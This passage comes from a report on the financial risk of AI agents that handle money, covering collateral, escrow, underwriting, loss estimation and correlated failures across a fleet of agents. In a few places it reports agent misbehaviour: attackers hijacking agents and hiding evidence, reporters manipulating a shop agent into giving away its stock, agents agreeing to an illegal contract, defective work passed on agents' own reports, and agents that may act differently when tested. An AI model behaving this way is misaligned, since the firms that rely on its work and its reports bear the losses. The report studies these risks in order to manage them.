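Suppose the dealer pledges $200,000 in cash against the treasury agent's two forwards, which are worth a net $50,000 to the distributor. The collateral exceeds that value, so the replacement cost falls from $50,000 to zero. The excess also lowers the multiplier on the $160,000 add-on:

**Multiplier = 0.05 + 0.95 × exp[(50,000 − 200,000) / (2 × 0.95 × 160,000)] = 0.63**

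**Exposure = 1.4 × (0 + 0.63 × $160,000) = about $141,000**

The benefit of each extra dollar shrinks as the collateral grows:

| Cash collateral | Replacement cost | Multiplier | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 1 | $294,000 |
| $50,000 | $0 | 1 | $224,000 |
| $200,000 | $0 | 0.63 | about $141,000 |
| $500,000 | $0 | 0.27 | about $60,000 |

The first $50,000 secures money the dealer would owe today. The rest protects the distributor only if the forwards gain value before the dealer fails. Because of the Basel Committee's 5% floor on the multiplier, no amount of collateral would bring this exposure under $11,200.

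The $141,000, like the $294,000, is an estimate. If the euro rose 10%, the forwards would be worth about $450,000. If the dealer then failed, the distributor could keep the $200,000 and still lose $250,000.

Securities count for less than cash because they are subject to a haircut, a deduction for possible price falls. For contracts without regular margin payments, the haircut allows for price changes over a period of up to a year. With a 30% haircut, for example, $200,000 of shares would count as $140,000, and the distributor's exposure would be about $169,000.

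Margin is collateral that the parties exchange under rules agreed in advance. Variation margin is paid, often daily, by the party whose contracts have lost value to the other party. Initial margin is extra collateral posted at the start. If one party defaults, it covers price moves between that party's last payment and the day the other party replaces the contracts.

Most margin agreements leave some exposure uncovered. If the dealer pays only once it owes more than $100,000, and makes no transfer smaller than $10,000, its debt to the distributor could reach $110,000 before it had to send anything. A stricter agreement, with no threshold and daily payments, would reduce the SA-CCR exposure on the two forwards to about $81,000. That is well below the exposure with $200,000 of fixed collateral, because the add-on would cover price moves over ten business days instead of a year.

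The distributor would have to pay margin too. If the euro fell by 5%, the forwards would be worth −$150,000, and the distributor might have to send the dealer that amount the same day. Without margin, it would not have to pay until the contracts fell due. A treasury agent with no limit on new positions could therefore drain the company's account through margin calls, even if it made no payments itself.

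The distributor could also lose cash it has posted as margin if the dealer defaults and does not return it (Basel Committee, 2024). If the distributor had posted $100,000 of initial margin and owed the dealer nothing, it could lose the full amount. It should ask for the margin to be held in a segregated account that the dealer's other creditors cannot reach.

Collateral from the dealer does not cover losses from the treasury agent's own bad trades.

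### What escrow protects

If the distributor's agent pays $12,000 into escrow for packaging and the supplier goes bankrupt before shipping, the distributor gets its money back. With escrow, the distributor no longer has to choose between paying early and buying on credit.

Escrow offers much less protection against a mistaken order. If the supplier delivers $12,000 of packaging that nobody needs, it has met the condition and receives the money. The distributor could add the condition that an employee confirm the order, which would give staff time to notice the mistake. But unless the contract with the supplier contains the same condition, the distributor may still owe the price.

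Software can run the escrow if it can check the result. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes one agent hiring another for a computation and placing the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it finished the work, and the program checks the proof and pays. No such proof exists for the delivery of a pallet of boxes, so someone has to report whether the boxes arrived and match the order.

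### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules that combines escrow, collateral and insurance. Two of the paper's seven authors work for t54.ai, whose GitHub account hosts the code. The standard applies when a customer hires an outside provider's agent, called the business agent. Both sides sign an agreement that fixes the task, fee, deadlines and test for success.

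The standard treats the fee separately from the principal, which here means the customer's money that the agent must handle to do the job, not the party the agent acts for. If an agent is writing a report, it needs only a fee, which can stay in escrow until someone has checked the report. But an agent that exchanges currency needs the customer's money before there is any result to check, so escrow cannot protect that money.

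The customer locks the fee in escrow, the business agent submits its work, and an evaluator compares the work with the agreement. The fee then goes to the business agent or back to the customer.

The path for the customer's principal has more steps:

1. The business agent asks an underwriter, a party that takes on the risk of loss for a premium, to cover the job.
2. The underwriter refuses, or quotes a premium and the collateral that the business agent must post.
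3. The human customer pays the premium, and the business agent locks up the collateral.
4. The customer's side approves the release of the money. If an assistant agent represents the customer, it must sign, and so must either the human or the underwriter.
5. The business agent does the job and submits evidence, such as a bank receipt, for the evaluator to check.
6. If a covered failure occurred, the customer files a claim and the underwriter pays the loss, up to the policy limit. The business agent can forfeit its collateral.

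In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges 20 cents and asks the business agent for $1 of collateral.

If the underwriter refuses the job, the customer declines the premium or the business agent will not post collateral, the job stops unless a human overrides the decision. That person must sign to accept the full risk, and the customer's money then has no cover. A firm using the standard could forbid staff to override above a certain amount.

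The standard would not help the distributor with its existing purchasing agents, because the distributor runs them itself and any collateral they posted would be its own money. If it hired a provider's agents instead, it could require these terms, but the cover would apply to money released for a job, so orders the agents placed on credit would need separate protection.

### Setting the collateral and the premium

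The standard leaves pricing to each underwriter. To test it, Hua and colleagues use a simple set of formulas:

**Collateral = M / (1 + exp[−s × (p − m)])**

**Fair premium = p × (M − collateral)**

**Premium charged = fair premium × (1 + loading)**

M is the money released to the agent, and p is the underwriter's estimate of the probability of a covered failure. The midpoint, m, is the probability at which the business agent must post half of M as collateral. The steepness, s, determines how sharply the required collateral rises around m. The fair premium equals the underwriter's expected payout after collateral, and the loading is an extra charge for the underwriter's costs, capital and profit.

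Take a $1,000 job with an estimated failure probability of 0.15, a midpoint of 0.20 and a steepness of 10:

**Collateral = $1,000 / (1 + exp[0.5]) = about $378**

**Fair premium = 0.15 × ($1,000 − $378) = about $93**

If the job fails and the whole $1,000 is lost, the collateral covers $378 and the underwriter pays the other $622. A riskier job does not always mean a higher premium:

| Estimated failure probability | Collateral | Fair premium |
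|---|---|---|
| 5% | $182 | $41 |
| 15% | $378 | $93 |
| 30% | $731 | $81 |

At 30%, the business agent's collateral covers enough of the loss to leave the underwriter less to insure. A low premium therefore does not necessarily mean that the customer's job is safe.

The loading determines whether cover is worth buying. Without cover, the customer in the $1,000 example loses $150 on average, so a premium of $93, with no loading, is a good price. A 60% loading raises the premium to about $149, which is barely worth paying. At 100% it is $187, and a customer who cares only about the average loss would go without cover.

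### A simulated underwriter

Hua and colleagues ran these formulas on 5,000 simulated jobs. They invented the parameters and did not try to match real failure rates. The typical job put about $55 at stake, the average failure probability was 15%, and every failure lost the full amount.

Simulated customers estimated the risk from 100 past jobs and bought cover if their expected loss exceeded the premium. The chance that a business agent would post the required collateral fell from 90% when the amount was negligible to 10% when it equalled the full value of the job. For the $1,000 job above, the chance would be about 60%. Half of the customers whose agent refused went ahead without cover, and the rest cancelled.

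| Underwriter's policy | Customers who chose cover | Fall in customers' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, no loading | 44.6% | 61% | −1,412 |
| Accurate estimates, 100% loading | 12.6% | 24% | Positive |

Hua and colleagues conclude from the first row that an underwriter needs a loading to stay solvent. The advice is sensible, but the balance of −1,412 is weak evidence for it. An underwriter in this model with accurate estimates and no loading breaks even on average, so a small deficit in one run could be bad luck. A 10% loading left a balance of 3,419, and a 60% loading left the highest balance, 9,431.

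The reductions in customers' losses are overstated because they leave out premiums. A customer who paid $93 for cover on a successful job counts as having lost nothing.

Bad estimates did far more damage than a low loading. When the underwriter missed every risky job and charged no loading, the formula set both the failure probability and the premium to zero. Adoption rose to 82% and customers appeared well protected, but the underwriter's balance ended at −67,483, and it could not have paid their claims without more capital. A firm choosing an underwriter should therefore ask about its reserves and its record of paying claims, because a cheap and popular product may be underpriced.

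### Deciding whether the agent did the job

The Agentic Risk Standard relies on its evaluator to decide whether a job succeeded. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue that all escrow and underwriting depend on such a decision, and that payment and authorisation records do not provide one. They designed RAILS to provide one. Both work for Evolutionairy AI, the company developing RAILS.

In one RAILS example, a user wants a 100-watt laptop charger and lets an agent spend up to $60 at approved shops. The agent buys a 65-watt charger for $45. The payment is valid and the shop sends exactly what the agent ordered, so an escrow that depended only on delivery would release the money. RAILS compares the delivered charger's specification with the user's original requirement and finds that the purchase doesn't meet it. It then instructs the payment network to hold or reverse the payment, if the network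 can. But if the agent had written "65 watts" into the requirement, the purchase would have passed the check.

RAILS also ranks evidence by how hard it is for the agent to fake. The agent's own report ranks lowest, receipts from independent systems rank higher, and cryptographic proof ranks highest. The parties agree on a minimum, and a check that relies on anything weaker does not count.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested this rule with nine language models on synthetic reports of completed work. When the models relied on the agent's word alone, they approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work, depending on the model. Under RAILS, all nine approved none of it, which follows almost directly from a rule that excludes the agent's word. Without RAILS, four models also approved no defective work, but they approved only 42% to 50% of the good work.

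A strict minimum has the same drawback. In a separate simulation, when every job required strong evidence, no work cleared if the evidence was thin. Lowering the requirement for small jobs allowed 40.7% of the work to clear. In a purchasing department, each refusal could leave a supplier waiting to be paid for finished work.

RAILS uses one score for each job to set the checks, the payment delay and the collateral. The score rises with the agent's authority, the money at stake, the ambiguity of the task, how hard the action is to reverse, the agent's record of problems and the sensitivity of the field.

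| Score | Checks | Payment | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One fixed rule | Immediate | None |
| Moderate | A fixed rule and a judgement of the content | After a short appeal period | Small |
| Elevated | Several kinds of check | Held in escrow | Moderate |
| Critical | Several kinds of check and a human arbiter | After a long delay | The full amount |

In the paper's example of a moderate job, a coding agent earns $1,500 for fixing a fault in a payment system and posts $500 of collateral. It fixes the fault but adds a software component that the agreement prohibits. The customer's escrow releases $1,300 and keeps $200 to pay for removing the component. The collateral stays locked for a 24-hour appeal period.

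The distributor could use the idea without adopting the protocol. It might pay $200 for office supplies immediately but wait a day before releasing a first payment of $5,000 to a new supplier. It would have to score related purchases together, because an agent could otherwise split a large order into small ones that each pass with a single check.

The score does not measure how much the distributor could lose. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan let each user set the formula and thresholds, and leave other institutions to hold the collateral and absorb any loss beyond it.

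### Insurance limits and exclusions

An insurer pays only for the kinds of loss its policy describes, and older types of policy may not describe the ways agents lose money. A fraud policy might cover losses caused by a criminal who impersonates the distributor, but not the $25,000 the distributor's own agent pays for goods nobody needs. A liability policy generally covers claims for harm to others, so it may not pay a supplier's ordinary invoice. A policy against software failure may not apply if the software worked as designed and the agent chose badly.

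Before relying on a policy, the distributor should ask the insurer in writing how it would treat four cases:

- An attacker takes control of an agent and pays a fraudster.
- An agent exceeds a numerical limit because a control failed.
- An agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong goods.
- The treasury agent makes a forward trade that loses money.

The fourth case is the hardest to insure because the loss on a forward may have no maximum. The third case requires someone to decide whether a purchase was wrong or merely disappointing. American Express avoids that question in its promised cover by reserving the right to reject claims based on subjective instructions.

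Some insurance is designed for agents. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan mention the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines a certification standard called AIUC-1 with audits and insurance. They point out that certification assesses an agent or its provider in advance, so someone must still decide whether a particular action failed. A buyer should ask whether the cover continues if the provider changes the model after the audit.

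The policyholder usually has duties too, for example to report losses promptly and keep records. It must also describe its controls accurately when it applies. If the distributor told an insurer that every order was checked against a $15,000 limit, but agents could order through a supplier's website without that check, the insurer might dispute a claim for those orders.

An insurance payout depends on the policy limits and on the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. If one agent lost its full $40,000, the distributor could recover at most $30,000 with a $10,000 deductible, perhaps months later.

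### When many claims arrive together

Suppose the policy also has a limit of $250,000 per event and $500,000 per year. The distributor's 20 purchasing agents share a model, and one fault makes each of them commit $40,000. If the distributor recovers nothing from suppliers, it loses $800,000. The insurer's share then depends on how the policy defines an event:

| How the policy counts the failure | Insurer pays | Distributor bears |
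|---|---|---|
| One event | $250,000 | $550,000 |
| 20 separate events | $500,000 | $300,000 |

The distributor should settle this definition before it buys the policy, since the difference of $250,000 comes entirely from the wording.

Claims that arrive together can also ruin an insurer whose prices are right on average. Suppose an underwriter covers 100 jobs like the $1,000 example and collects fair premiums of about $9,300. If the jobs fail independently, it can expect about 15 failures and payouts of about $9,300. If instead there is a 15% chance that one fault makes all 100 jobs fail together, the average payout is the same, but the underwriter owes about $62,000 when the fault occurs. Even with a 100% loading, it would have collected less than $19,000. Hua and colleagues did not test this case because their simulation drew each job independently.

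Collateral can lose value just when an agent fails and the collateral is needed. An agent provider might post tokens it issued, and their price could collapse once customers learn that its agents have failed. If the $378 of collateral on each job fell by half, the underwriter would owe $811 per failure instead of $622. Similarly, a dealer's own shares would be nearly worthless as security against that dealer's bankruptcy. Cash and short-term government bonds are much safer because their value does not depend on the party that posted them.

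Xu proposes that agents without assets pledge their reputation, a score based on their past work that falls if they default. The threat of a lower score might make a provider more careful, but the distributor could not use the score to pay a supplier.

If the insurer fails, the distributor has to claim against it alongside the other policyholders. A public guarantee scheme may pay part of the claim, but these schemes often cap their payments and may exclude larger businesses.

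## Estimating how likely and how large losses are

One of the distributor's purchasing agents can commit at most $40,000 in a day, but that ceiling doesn't show whether to expect a loss that large once a year or once a century. The distributor needs an estimate of that frequency to judge whether an insurance premium is reasonable or to compare two agents that have the same ceiling.

Deciding which payments to check also requires an estimate of how likely and how large losses are. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. If one in 1,000 routine $5,000 payments goes to the wrong party and is never recovered, reviewing them prevents an average loss of $4 per payment, which is less than the review costs. If 2% of first payments to new suppliers are lost this way, reviewing a $5,000 first payment prevents an average loss of $80.

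### Three factors in an expected loss

Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula banks use for loans:

**Expected loss = probability of a harmful action × severity after recovery × reach**

The probability depends on how many steps the agent takes. If each step has the same chance h of being harmful, regardless of what happened before, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is:

**1 − (1 − h)^T**

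Severity is the damage left after the firm recovers what it can. The recovered share equals the chance of detecting the error in time multiplied by the chance of undoing it once detected. Reach is the paper's blast radius, measured here in money.

Suppose a distributor's purchasing agent makes 500 payments of $5,000, and each has a 0.001 chance of going to the wrong party. The distributor notices 80% of errors in time and reverses 75% of those, so on average it recovers 60% of the misdirected money and loses 40%. The expected loss is 0.39 × 40% × $5,000, or about $787.

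| Payments | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors | Loss from the formula | Loss counting every error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 0.5 | $787 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | $1,265 | $2,000 |

Doubling the number of payments doubles the average number of errors, but it less than doubles the probability of at least one error, because a run with three errors counts the same as a run with one. The formula therefore suits an agent that someone stops after its first error. If the agent keeps working, the distributor should use the last column.

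Both columns assume that errors are independent, but an agent's errors often come in runs. One fault sent the accounting agent into a loop of more than 15,000 calls, so the agent's chance of a harmful step was tiny before the fault and close to 100% afterwards.

### Wrong-way risk

In banking, wrong-way risk means that a counterparty tends to owe the most when it is most likely to fail. Nagaraj and Lee apply the idea to agents. An attacker who takes control of an agent can at the same time make harmful actions more likely, gain access to more accounts and hide the evidence staff would need to recover the money.

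The hypothetical figures below show why this matters. An attack takes place on 3 days in 100.

| | Ordinary day | Day with an attack | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action | 1% | 80% | 3.37% |
| Share of the money lost after recovery | 20% | 90% | 22.1% |
| Reach | $5,000 | $40,000 | $6,050 |
| Expected loss | $10 | $28,800 | $874 |

The expected loss is $874 a day, about 19 times the $45 found by multiplying the three averages, because the high values all occur on the same days.

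The distributor can avoid this mistake by recording the total loss from each incident instead of averaging the factors separately. In this example, harmful actions occur on 3.37% of days and cost about $25,900 each, and multiplying these two figures gives the correct average. This works only if the records include some attacks.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, each with 12 steps at which it could do harm. An attack affected 3% of the sessions. It raised the chance of financial harm at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cut the recoverable share of a loss from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the agent's reach by 2.5. Under the formula above, the chance of financial harm at least once in a session rises from about 5% to 91%. The agent could also make rare, irreversible transfers with a median size of $80,000.

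Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated losses averaged $1,775. Only one session in 1,000 lost more than $373,084, the 99.9% quantile. Attacks caused the losses in 98% of the 1% of sessions that lost the most. Nagaraj and Lee chose all the parameters for illustration, so the dollar amounts do not predict what a real agent would lose. But the simulation shows that combining the factors incorrectly can halve the estimate even when every average is correct.

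### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Without any controls, the simulated agent had a 99% value at risk of about $17,000 and a 99% expected shortfall of about $166,000. In other words, only 1% of sessions lost more than $17,000, but those sessions lost about $166,000 on average. A firm that looked only at the value at risk might therefore set aside about a tenth of what it would need to cover the average loss in those sessions.

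The expected shortfall also shows that the worst 1% of sessions accounted for more than 90% of the average loss, since 1% of $166,000 is $1,660 and the average was $1,775. Reducing small, frequent errors would therefore barely change the total.

Nagaraj and Lee then added human review and better recovery. With enough of both, the value at risk fell below their acceptable limit of $2,500. The expected shortfall stayed above the limit because, although reviewers stopped most of the irreversible transfers, each one they missed still cost about $80,000. A firm that relied on value at risk alone would have approved the agent despite these losses.

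Extra review also brought diminishing returns. The first units of review capacity each reduced the value at risk by about $4,056, and the last by $589. Even at its most effective, review left about 6.6 irreversible transfers per 10,000 sessions. At that rate, a firm running a million sessions a year would have about 660 such transfers.

Expected shortfall is hard to estimate well because it depends on very few observations. A firm with records of 1,000 sessions would base its 99% figure on the ten worst. One unusually large loss could double that figure, and if the records happen to contain no such loss, the agent could look safer than it is.

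A ceiling makes poor data less of a problem. If the payment and ordering systems enforce the $40,000 limit, a purchasing agent's expected shortfall for one day cannot exceed $40,000.

### Holding capital against an agent's losses

A bank charges borrowers enough to cover its expected losses and holds capital for larger losses. The Basel formula for banks that use their own risk estimates bases this capital on the gap between the expected loss and the 99.9% quantile of losses. For a single session of the simulated agent, that gap is about $371,000.

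Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent of capital, partly because safeguards do not work like money. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss wherever it occurs, but an extra hour of review may catch nothing, and a kill switch helps only if someone uses it in time. This is a good reason not to treat safeguards as a reserve, but a firm can still hold money in reserve against what its agents might lose.

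The point about irreversible harm holds for leaked data but not for irrevocable payments, because a loss can be absorbed even if the transaction can't be reversed. A bank that writes off a loan doesn't get the money back, but it holds capital to absorb such losses.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that no amount of detection and recovery can reduce the risk of irreversible harm to an acceptable level. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That is true of an instant transfer, but not of one the bank holds until a second person approves it. In their own simulation, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined.

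A reserve of $40,000 would cover the most that one purchasing agent could commit for the distributor in a day. The distributor cannot calculate a similar reserve for the treasury agent because that agent still has no limit on new positions.

### Trace-economic underwriting

An insurer could charge everyone who uses the same agent the same premium, but the agent might only read documents for one customer and move money for another. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose setting the price from the customer, the task and the trace, which is the log of the agent's actions. They call this trace-economic underwriting. It works in four steps:

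1. Software sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying.
2. It scores the action on its reach, uncertainty, timing and how clearly the log ties any loss to the agent. It then multiplies the result by a score for irreversibility, which is 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed financial transaction and 1 for a permanent deletion.
3. It combines the average score with the average of the highest scores, so that one dangerous action can dominate a long and otherwise harmless session. A formula converts the result into a probability of failure.
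4. It multiplies this probability by the loss the customer could claim, after the deductible and policy limit.

In one example, a coding agent repairs some software and then updates a live customer database without a trial run. The estimated probability of failure is 5.9% before the update and 22.6% after it. A final check of the database lowers the estimate to 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is higher, at $12,324, because the insurer adds a charge for tail losses. A rule that stopped the agent whenever an irreversible action would push the probability of failure above 15% would have blocked the update.

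Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 synthetic sessions and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. On the synthetic sessions, the average pricing error fell from about $17,700 with a single price to $569 with trace pricing. They assigned the real traces to four types of customer, then priced each type using a model calibrated only on the other three:

| Type of customer | Traces | Average error, one price for all | Average error, trace pricing |
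|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 709 | $4,067 | $271 |
| Read-only | 162 | $2,558 | $10 |
| Support | 88 | $2,322 | $154 |
| Financial | 41 | $6,080 | $1,890 |

No claims data existed, so these errors do not measure how far the prices were from real insurance claims. Xu and colleagues instead used fixed rules to calculate the "correct" loss for each real trace, and the prices drew on much of the same information. They generated the synthetic traces from the failure probabilities that the method was supposed to estimate. Close agreement is therefore unsurprising. The evidence is thinnest for financial work, which has only 41 traces, all from coding agents.

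An expert accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but does not confirm the dollar amounts. A more independent test checked whether the scores could predict which of 5,000 coding runs failed. Given one failed run and one successful run, the scores ranked the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is useful for deciding what to review first but too low to support a precise premium.

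Better prices did not reduce losses. For that, Xu and colleagues used the traces to decide when to interrupt an agent, and did so only if the expected saving exceeded the cost of the interruption. On the real traces, this cut the 95% expected shortfall by 72%:

| Control | Sessions interrupted or reviewed | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt every use of a dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
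| Review when a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Interrupt when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The savings are calculated from assumptions about how much loss an interruption prevents, because nobody reran the sessions. The decision rule is still sensible, and the distributor could apply it to payments using its own estimates.

Accurate prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. Its premiums rarely covered its claims and costs unless they included a large charge for tail losses. With the largest charge tested, they did so in 79.8% of cases, up from 4.5%, but fewer customers bought cover. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because an insurer cannot build comparable records for an agent that might do anything.

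### How agents have performed with money

The AI-run shop in Anthropic's office has one of the longer public records. Anthropic reports that the steepest loss in the first phase, which lasted about a month in 2025, came from a single batch of underpriced metal cubes.

By the end of the second phase, weeks with losses had largely disappeared. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. The improvement therefore shows that the agent got better at running a shop, but not that it could safely control a bank account.

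The second phase also tested supervision by another agent. The supervising agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Both were ready to agree a contract fixing the price of onions for January, in effect a small forward trade, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts.

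The shop did worse when people tried to exploit it. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a version at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. No one could have predicted this loss from an average of the profitable weeks.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, has since given agents larger budgets. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop whose agent received $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The company also signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, so its financial commitment to the shop is much larger than the agent's budget.

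By April 2026 the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent predicted a profit within three months, but its owners thought this unlikely. In September the shop was still losing money fast, according to a visitor's account summarised by Slashdot. The company's café in Stockholm started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes strong business after two weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether the café will be profitable.

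Results from trading have become less encouraging. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents could trade profitably in live markets and often beat buying and holding. One combination of agent and model gained 40.83% on Tesla shares, although no agent was consistently best. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a simple rule that followed price trends earned more than any of the six agents tested. Some of the agents beat a US stock index fund, but they earned just as much without the news headlines they were supposed to use.

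The largest test with real money had a similar result. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 user-funded accounts in which agents traded cryptocurrency for 21 days. The agents showed no ability to predict the direction of prices. A later group, which traded mostly with simulated money, lost money and did worse than its retail benchmark. The distributor should therefore not count on trading profits to offset its treasury agent's losses.

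### What a short record can miss

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a year of daily returns from one run was not enough to tell most of the models apart. Rare losses are much harder to measure than daily returns, because most records contain none.

If an agent completes n independent transactions without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is no higher than about 3/n.

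| Transactions without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this rate would cause in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even these limits hold only if conditions stay the same. If the provider replaces the model or the distributor gives the agent a new tool, the old record may no longer apply. Attackers also change their methods, and Nagaraj and Lee warn that an agent that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. The distributor can't treat the records of its 20 purchasing agents as independent, because the agents share a model.

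Losses missing from a firm's data can make up most of the total. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, one session in 1,000 lost more than $373,084. A firm that observed 1,000 sessions would have a 37% chance of seeing no loss that large. It could then greatly underestimate the average loss, with nothing in the data to suggest a problem.

A firm can supplement its record with other evidence. Nagaraj and Lee recommend estimating the frequency of incidents separately from their size, as banks do for fraud and system failures. The distributor might estimate frequency from its own near misses and size from published cases such as the $50,000 cloud bill. Xu and colleagues suggest starting from hypothetical scenarios and revising the estimates as claims and near misses accumulate.

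The estimate will remain a wide range for some time. After 250 working days without a serious failure, the chance of one on any given day could still be as high as 1.2%. With a $40,000 ceiling, a purchasing agent's expected loss from such failures would be at most $480 a day. The same record would put no upper limit on the treasury agent's expected loss, because a single failure could cost any amount.

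## Adding exposure across agents

Each of the distributor's purchasing agents can commit at most $40,000 in a day, so all 20 can commit at most $800,000. This total does not show how often the agents might fail together, or how much of the money could go to a single supplier. To find out, the manager can work in this order:

1. Count any money that several agents share only once.
2. Add up the ceilings of all the agents that act for the same principal.
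3. Regroup the total by counterparty, AI model and payment provider.
4. Estimate how much the agents could lose together, and how often.

Only the joint estimate needs probabilities, and it depends mostly on whether the agents tend to fail at the same time.

### Adding up the ceilings

All 20 agents pay from the same $2 million account. A manager who listed the whole balance under each agent would count the same money 20 times and report $40 million. Together, the agents can pay at most the account balance or the sum of their limits, whichever is smaller. Unpaid orders add to this exposure.

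| How long the agents run | Sum of payment limits | Most they can pay | Unpaid orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $500,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| The 54-hour weekend (three calendar days) | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 | $1.8 million |
| Five days | $2.5 million | $2 million | $300,000 | $2.3 million |

(The figures assume that no new money enters the account.)

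The treasury agent has no limit on new positions, so the combined exposure of the 21 agents has no ceiling, and the manager should state this beside the $800,000. The total should exclude the treasury agent's $294,000 because that figure is not a ceiling.

The manager should also check which company each agent binds. If eight of the purchasing agents bought for a subsidiary, $320,000 of the total would belong to the subsidiary and $480,000 to the parent. A subsidiary with $200,000 of its own money could go bankrupt even though the group could afford the loss. If the parent had guaranteed the subsidiary's debts, the parent's exposure would rise to $800,000, but the group's total would still be $800,000 because the group can lose the subsidiary's $320,000 only once.

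### Concentrations that individual limits miss

Suppose the distributor notices that all its agents could pay the same supplier in advance, and caps advance payments at $100,000 per supplier. The next day, 20 agents each pay $25,000 in advance, four to each of five suppliers. Each supplier receives $100,000, which is within the cap, and every agent stays within its daily limit. But if all five suppliers belong to one group, and the group fails before shipping, the distributor could lose $500,000. The cap limits the distributor's exposure to the group only if the manager knows who owns the suppliers.

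The largest counterparty may be one that no agent chose. If the bank that holds the $2 million account is also the dealer on the two forwards, the distributor has about $2.3 million at risk with that bank, before any deposit insurance. Checking each agent against its own limit would not reveal this total.

Grouping by model shows that the whole $800,000 depends on one model. The manager should also ask which models the firm's software suppliers use. An invoice-checking service that runs on the same model as the purchasing agents might approve the payments it should catch.

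If the payment provider's software stopped checking the daily limits, the agents could empty the account in a day, and the total exposure would rise from $800,000 to $2.3 million.

One payment of $5,000 appears under a supplier, a model and a provider, so the manager should never add these groupings together.

### The same expected loss with a different tail

Suppose each purchasing agent has a 1% chance per day of wrongly using its whole $40,000 ceiling. The expected loss for all 20 agents is 20 × 1% × $40,000, or $8,000 a day, whether the agents fail separately or together. The other figures differ greatly:

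| | Agents fail independently | One fault makes all 20 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of any loss | 18% | 1% |
| Chance of losing $120,000 or more | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected shortfall at the 99% level | about $84,000 | $800,000 |
| Chance of losing $800,000 | practically zero | 1% |

If the agents failed independently, the distributor would lose something on almost one day in five, but rarely more than $80,000. If they shared a fault, it would usually lose nothing, but would lose $800,000 on two or three working days a year. After a few months without a loss, the shared-fault arrangement would therefore look safer, even though it is more dangerous.

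The $800,000 ceiling is the same in both columns. A manager who wants to know whether the firm could survive the worst day can use it without estimating any correlation. The loss distribution is more useful for setting a reserve, since few firms can afford to hold the full sum of their ceilings in cash.

### The single-factor model

Real agents probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Banks face the same question about borrowers, who may default because of their own bad luck or because of a recession. The single-factor model represents both causes with random numbers. Applied to agents, it makes an agent fail when:

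**√r × F + √(1 − r) × ε < threshold**

The common factor, F, is the same for every agent on a given day. A very low value might represent a faulty model update or an attack on all the agents. The agent's own luck, ε, is independent of F and of the other agents' luck. F and ε both follow a standard normal distribution. The threshold sets how often an agent fails, and is −2.33 for a 1% chance of failure.

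The correlation parameter, r, determines how much the common factor matters. At 0 the agents fail independently, and at 1 they all fail together. The table applies the model to the 20 purchasing agents. It shows the average loss on a day when F is at its 1-in-100 or 1-in-1,000 worst:

| r | Agents' chance of failing, 1-in-100 day | Average loss | Agents' chance of failing, 1-in-1,000 day | Average loss |
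|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $8,000 | 1% | $8,000 |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | $60,000 | 15% | $116,000 |
| 0.55 | 19% | $148,000 | 48% | $384,000 |
| 0.9 | 35% | $282,000 | 97% | $778,000 |

In every row, each agent fails on 1% of days overall, so the manager cannot tell from individual agents' records which row applies. The manager has to look at how often several agents failed on the same day.

### A simulated fleet on one model

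Nagaraj and Lee used the single-factor model to simulate groups of up to 256 customer-service agents. Attacks again affected 3% of sessions, and r was 0.55. These parameters are illustrative too. They then calculated how much money per agent would cover losses at the 99% level, leaving out the irreversible transfers.

| Group | 99% requirement per agent | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 | $2,245 |
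| 256 independent agents | $153 | about $39,000 |
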